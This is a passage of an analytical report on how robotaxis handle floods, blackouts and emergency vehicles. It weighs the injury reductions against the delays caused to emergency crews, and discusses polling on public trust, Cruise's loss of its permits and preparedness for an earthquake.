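No fixed response is right for a puddle, a fire engine and a flooded underpass. A car that always stops will hold up traffic at the puddle and block the fire engine, but one that always continues slowly will drive into the underpass.

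A fixed alarm threshold doesn't work. If the probability of danger were 0.5% at both a puddle and a flooded underpass, the car should drive through the puddle but stop at the underpass, where the possible harm is greater. The software therefore needs an estimate of the possible harm as well as a score for how strange the scene looks.

Some of these decisions are much less sensitive to the figures than others. The harm at the underpass would have to be 300 times smaller before driving on became the better choice. On the street with the fire engine, the decision would change if the box might be a person. With a harm of 10,000, the car should stop whenever the probability of danger is above 0.2%.

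An empty car has no passengers who could drown in deep water, which lowers *H*. But *H* doesn't fall to zero, because the car could still trap rescuers' vehicles or float into someone.

Slowing down can be a good first step because it gives the sensors more time to improve the estimate of *p*, but the car must still decide while it has room to stop. In San Antonio, the car slowed but then drove on into the water.

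Waymo does not appear to have published how its software weighs these harms. Weighing them wrongly can cause trouble, as the school bus fault shows.

### Turning back, pulling aside and getting help

A car often has more than two options, and it should choose the one with the lowest expected harm. Each of the remaining options depends on different conditions.

| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
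|---|---|---|
| Turning back | Early detection, room to turn and a clear way out | The car blocks the road halfway through the turn, as may have happened with the ambulance in Austin |
| Pulling aside | A free space that is dry, firm and out of the way of emergency crews | The car chooses a bad place, such as the flooded church car park in Atlanta |
| Asking a person | Software that detects the problem, a working connection, a free member of staff and a clear view of the hazard | The answer comes too late or is wrong, as with the school bus in Austin |
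| Handing the car to a responder | Someone at the scene with the time, authority and training to move it, and controls they can use | The responder has more urgent work, or the car has no steering wheel |

Turning back is usually the best option when the car detects the problem early. Like going round the block, which the San Francisco firefighter suggested, it leaves the road free for others and doesn't require the car to understand the hazard. But it can be dangerous on a freeway.

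A car can still pull aside and wait for help when it is too late to turn back. It needs a map or sensors good enough to avoid stopping at fire station entrances, beside hydrants or on low ground. On a narrow street there may be no suitable space, and the car may do less harm by driving on to the next junction.

Asking a remote worker helps most when a person can recognise the missing information in the camera images, such as whether a worker at the scene is waving the car through. It helps much less with the depth of muddy water, which the remote worker can't measure either. Waiting for an answer also adds to the harm of stopping. If a car blocking a lane causes one unit of harm a minute, a nine-minute wait causes nine units, but the same wait in a parking space causes almost none. So where possible the car should pull aside before asking.

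Handing the car to a responder is a last resort, after signals and remote staff have failed, because it takes someone away from the emergency. The car must be stationary, let the responder in and switch reliably to manual control. It must not start driving itself again while the responder is getting in or out.

A car also needs a way to leave the traffic lane without a connection, as the stoppage in Wuhan suggests.

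## Public trust and the weight given to rare failures

People who agree about how robotaxis behave can still disagree about whether a city should allow them, because how much weight to give rare failures and avoided crashes is partly a question of values. Most of the failures that crash statistics miss have hurt nobody, while the crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have hurt hundreds of people.

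### What each side wants

Waymo bases its case on reducing injuries, citing medical professionals who call a safety record like its own a "public health breakthrough". On this view, a city that restricts robotaxis because they sometimes block the road accepts more injuries in exchange for fewer obstructions. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, also defended the company after the blackout. According to Mass Transit, he argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without a human check.

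San Francisco wants regulators to count the new hazards separately. California's decision to allow commercial driverless service "did not consider the new hazards" that the city had observed since 2022, according to SFMTA and SFCTA's *Joint Opening Comments* (2023). The county's transport authority later proposed a permit system with a limit for each kind of failure, in SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). A company would start with a small driverless fleet on quiet streets and expand only if it stayed within the limits. These are some of them, per million miles:

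| Event | First driverless stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Obstructions of emergency crews | 70 | 2 |
| Unplanned stops of over 2 minutes | 5,000 | 125 |
| Unplanned stops of over 15 minutes | 500 | 13 |
| Cars that someone has to retrieve | 70 | 2 |

The authority calls these limits placeholders and accepts that real ones would need local figures. The injury limit, for example, is the national average for human drivers, which includes quiet rural roads. Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would barely meet it, and would exceed it if the average crash hurt more than one person. Yet human drivers do far worse on the streets where Waymo operates.

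After the Austin shooting, Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Consumer Reports, argued that a company whose cars cannot handle lights and sirens should take the cars off the road until it proves that they can, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026).

It is hard to say what would prove that self-driving cars handle emergency scenes reliably. By the rule of three, a company's cars would have to handle 300 scenes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they fail at fewer than 1% of such scenes. If a car passes a scene once every 50,000 miles, that would take 15 million miles with safety drivers on board. Staged exercises would be quicker but less realistic. No amount of testing could prove that a car will never block an ambulance, and human drivers don't meet that standard either.

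NHTSA wants deployment to continue, with enforcement. In *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison said the technology's promise is too great to "discourage or prohibit", but that public trust requires "a cop on the beat". He called stopping in a lane for no apparent reason "odd and annoying", as distinct from unsafe behaviour that calls for enforcement. But such a stop becomes unsafe when an ambulance is behind the car, as he recognised in his July 2026 letter. Enforcement also comes after the failure, and the school bus recall shows that the first repair may not be enough.

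San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan has proposed charging companies when their cars impede an emergency response, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). This would give companies a reason to prevent obstructions that never lead to a recall. But the charge would be a "cost recovery fee", so it would presumably reflect the city's expenses and not the harm to a patient.

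### How many delays would cancel the gain

A rough calculation can test the claim that injury rates should carry the most weight. Waymo's figures imply 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have (3.77 − 0.67), including 0.2 fewer that cause serious injury or death. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that independent researchers estimated a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

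Delays to emergency crews are on the other side. The medical evidence is best for cardiac arrest, where minutes matter most. A study of 4,278 cases in Taipei found that each minute's delay in advanced life support cut the chance of survival by 7% (*Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*). *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention* (Goto, Funada and Goto, 2018) used Japanese records of 553,426 patients and found that each extra minute of response time reduced the odds of surviving a month without serious brain damage by 11%, though help from bystanders changed the size of this effect.

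A common formula multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor for every minute of delay:

survival after a delay of *d* minutes = *S* × (1 − *r*)^*d*

Here *S* is the chance of survival without the delay and *r* is the loss per minute. *Timing is survival* applies this formula to Norwegian towns. The formula is only an approximation. For Bergen, it predicts that 98.5% of patients would survive if someone called ten minutes earlier, which is not believable.

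The comparison also needs several assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes avoided | 0.2 per million miles | Waymo's figures |
| Human driving replaced | One mile per robotaxi mile | Assumption |
| Survival without the delay (*S*) | 10% | Slightly above most Asian and European averages |
| Loss per minute (*r*) | 10% | Rounded from the studies above |
| Share of blocked crews going to a cardiac arrest | 2% | Assumption |
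| Harm from delay to all other patients | None | Assumption, relaxed in the last column below |
| Weight of one death | Ten serious crashes | Assumption |

With these weights, avoiding 0.2 serious crashes per million miles counts as preventing 0.02 deaths. A ten-minute delay cuts a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival from 10% to 3.5%. Since 2% of blocked crews are going to such a patient, each delay causes 0.0013 deaths on average (0.065 × 0.02). About 15 such delays per million miles would cancel the gain (0.02 ÷ 0.0013).

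| Length of each delay | Chance of survival after it | Delays per million miles that cancel the gain | The same, if 20% of blocked calls are this urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 8.1% | 53 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 3.5% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 40 minutes | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |

Nobody knows the real number of delays. San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports about driverless cars, a spokesman told ABC7 San Francisco. If they all concerned the 82.4 million miles that Waymo had driven in the Bay Area by June 2026, the rate would be about 0.4 per million miles. That is surely too low, because the department had already written 55 reports about driverless cars by August 2023. At ten times that rate, about 4 per million miles, the gain would remain by a wide margin under the main assumptions, but it would disappear if the delays averaged ten minutes and a fifth of the calls were as urgent as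 a cardiac arrest.

The calculation leaves out factors on both sides. It excludes the 2.9 less-serious injury crashes avoided per million miles, and it should count only the extra delays robotaxis cause to ambulances, because human drivers block them too. But nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without passengers. If human drivers could provide the same journeys with half the mileage, the gain would fall by about half. The calculation also omits the possibility that a blocked fire engine endangers a whole building.

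The medical evidence is also less clear-cut than the formula. *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that patients who waited longer were more likely to have their hearts restart, perhaps because they differed from the other patients in other ways. Blocking one ambulance also need not delay care if another crew gets through. In Austin, the head of the ambulance service saw no effect on patients' outcomes, and a second official statement, reported in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), said there was no significant effect on their care. Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting* suggested that the obstruction "may well have a body count", but offered no evidence that it delayed help to any patient.

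The injuries avoided so far probably outweigh the emergency delays, which is a good argument against withdrawing every car. At 6 million miles a week, replacing Waymo's fleet with average human drivers would cause about 19 more injury crashes a week, roughly one of them serious.

The argument is much weaker against limits on obstructions, because a city doesn't have to accept blocked ambulances to get fewer crashes. Faster hotlines, geofences and better software can reduce the delays without making the cars worse at avoiding collisions. San Francisco's placeholder of two obstructions per million miles also looks reasonable, since it is below the break-even point in most rows of the table.

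Some people will reject this kind of calculation altogether. The patient in the ambulance did not choose to take part in a trial of driverless cars, and may not be comforted to know that a stranger avoided injury. The usual reply is that the stranger did not choose to share the road with drunk drivers either.

### What people tell pollsters

The best American survey is Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in one. Of these, 71% said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

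Riding in self-driving cars may make people trust them, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to try one. A survey by the research company Cox Automotive gives some support to the first explanation. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reported that 83% of riders in the survey said their opinion had improved after a ride. But Cox's respondents may have been unusually familiar with the cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reported that 18% of them had used a robotaxi. The share in Pew's survey was 5%.

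Of Cox's respondents who had never ridden in a self-driving car, 64% would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's record arguably meets that standard for injuries. Many people either don't know about that record, don't believe it, or also care about other things.

San Franciscans are fairly positive about self-driving cars, although they have seen more of the failures than almost anyone. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called the cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings (Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*). In Toronto, where Waymo started testing in October 2026, 36% supported paid rides without a human driver and 51% opposed them (HeadTopics' *64% of Torontonians back Waymo testing with human driver*). The questions differed, so the gap between the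 cities is only suggestive.

Fear seems to rise after well-publicised crashes. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after several crashes, two of them fatal (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). In January 2025 the share was 61%, down from 66% a year earlier (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025).

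It is harder to tell how failures without injuries affect trust, because none of these surveys measured opinion shortly before and after a car drove into floodwater or blocked an ambulance. The title of YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) continues "Impression declines, consideration accelerates". People can evidently think less of a company and still become more willing to use it.

Government safety rules may ease public concerns. In a 2026 poll, 61% of respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The group commissioned the poll and campaigns for such requirements, so the result deserves some caution.

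### Whether people judge machines more harshly

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants judged imaginary fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both made an error, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human, although one might expect people to forgive a human's mistake more readily. When only one driver was at fault, for overriding the other's correct course, they put more of the blame on that driver, whether it was the human or the machine.

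These results may not carry over to robotaxis, which have no human driver to share the blame. The experiments also concerned ordinary errors that kill a pedestrian, so they did not test whether people react more strongly to mistakes that hardly any attentive person would make, such as driving past cones into wet concrete. A stronger reaction would be reasonable up to a point, because a strange mistake suggests that the car may fail in other unexpected ways.

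### How Cruise lost its permits

On 17 August 2023, a week after California's vote for round-the-clock service, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off* that Cruise agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet immediately. Within a day, the company said publicly that the truck had been in the oncoming lane to get round a red light.

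On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and pinning her underneath. Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback, but the software had not recognised that someone was under the car.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had probably obscured the dragging and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that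 left the dragging out. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Both the failure and the disclosure were grounds for the suspension, so their effects cannot be fully separated. After the August crash, which Cruise explained quickly, the company had to halve its local fleet but kept its permits. When a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and kept operating while the agency investigated. The comparison is rough because the dragging caused much worse injuries than the August crash and exposed a dangerous flaw in the fallback stop.

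The dragging might well have led to a suspension even if Cruise had described it fully, but the poor disclosure probably did more than the dragging to prevent the company's recovery. Regulators depend on a company's own recordings to establish what went wrong and whether a repair works, so they have little evidence to rely on once they doubt its account.

The damage to regulators' trust is much clearer than any damage to the public's. AAA's first survey after the dragging found that 66% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, slightly below the 68% in an earlier survey described in Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. However, a larger change in San Francisco could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

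Waymo has also faced criticism for withholding information. Grayson Brulte, a consultant on self-driving policy, said the company did not help build public trust when it failed to explain why its cars had stalled in the blackout, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). His opinion is plausible, but he offered no measurement to support it. Waymo later released its stoppage figures, which makes its conduct quite different from Cruise's.

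### From a blackout to an earthquake

Koopman called the San Francisco blackout "a shot across the bow" and wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

A blackout is a useful warning if an earthquake would cause trouble in the same way. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a fleet would fail badly in an earthquake. A fleet with that weakness has a 90% chance of stalling in a large blackout, and a fleet without it has a 20% chance. These figures are invented. After a mass stall, the official should raise the estimate to 66%:

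0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

A car stuck in wet concrete would be much weaker evidence that a fleet would handle an earthquake badly. If the chance of such an incident were 50% for a fleet with that weakness and 40% for one without it, the estimated probability that the fleet has the weakness would rise only to 35%.

Like the blackout, an earthquake would put out traffic lights, send remote staff requests for help from many cars at once and leave emergency crews waiting on the phone. The main problem in the blackout was a queue for remote staff, though experts quoted by Axios first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. An earthquake could cause both problems. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) points out that cars without steering wheels would be especially hard to clear.

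Waymo has since changed how its cars handle traffic lights that have lost power, so the blackout is no longer direct evidence of how they would behave in another blackout. It is better evidence of how they would behave in an earthquake, because the change doesn't address debris, fires or a failed mobile network.

A single disaster could also change the earlier comparison of harms. With the same weights, the 55 serious crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided count as 5.5 deaths prevented. If stalled cars delayed help to 100 badly injured people after an earthquake, and lowered each person's chance of survival by 5.5 percentage points, the expected 5.5 additional deaths would cancel that gain. At its present mileage, the fleet would take about ten months to regain it.

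San Francisco's transport authority proposes to treat long stops and obstructions as early signs of future danger. But it tested its permit system on simulated data because companies did not publish enough real data, and nobody has yet shown that a fleet with more of these failures later injures more people. In one example of a milder failure preceding a worse one, a Waymo car got stranded in floodwater in San Antonio about two weeks before another ended up in a creek there.

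Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Such a drill could cut the cars' connection, block their routes and overload the emergency line with calls without putting a patient at risk.
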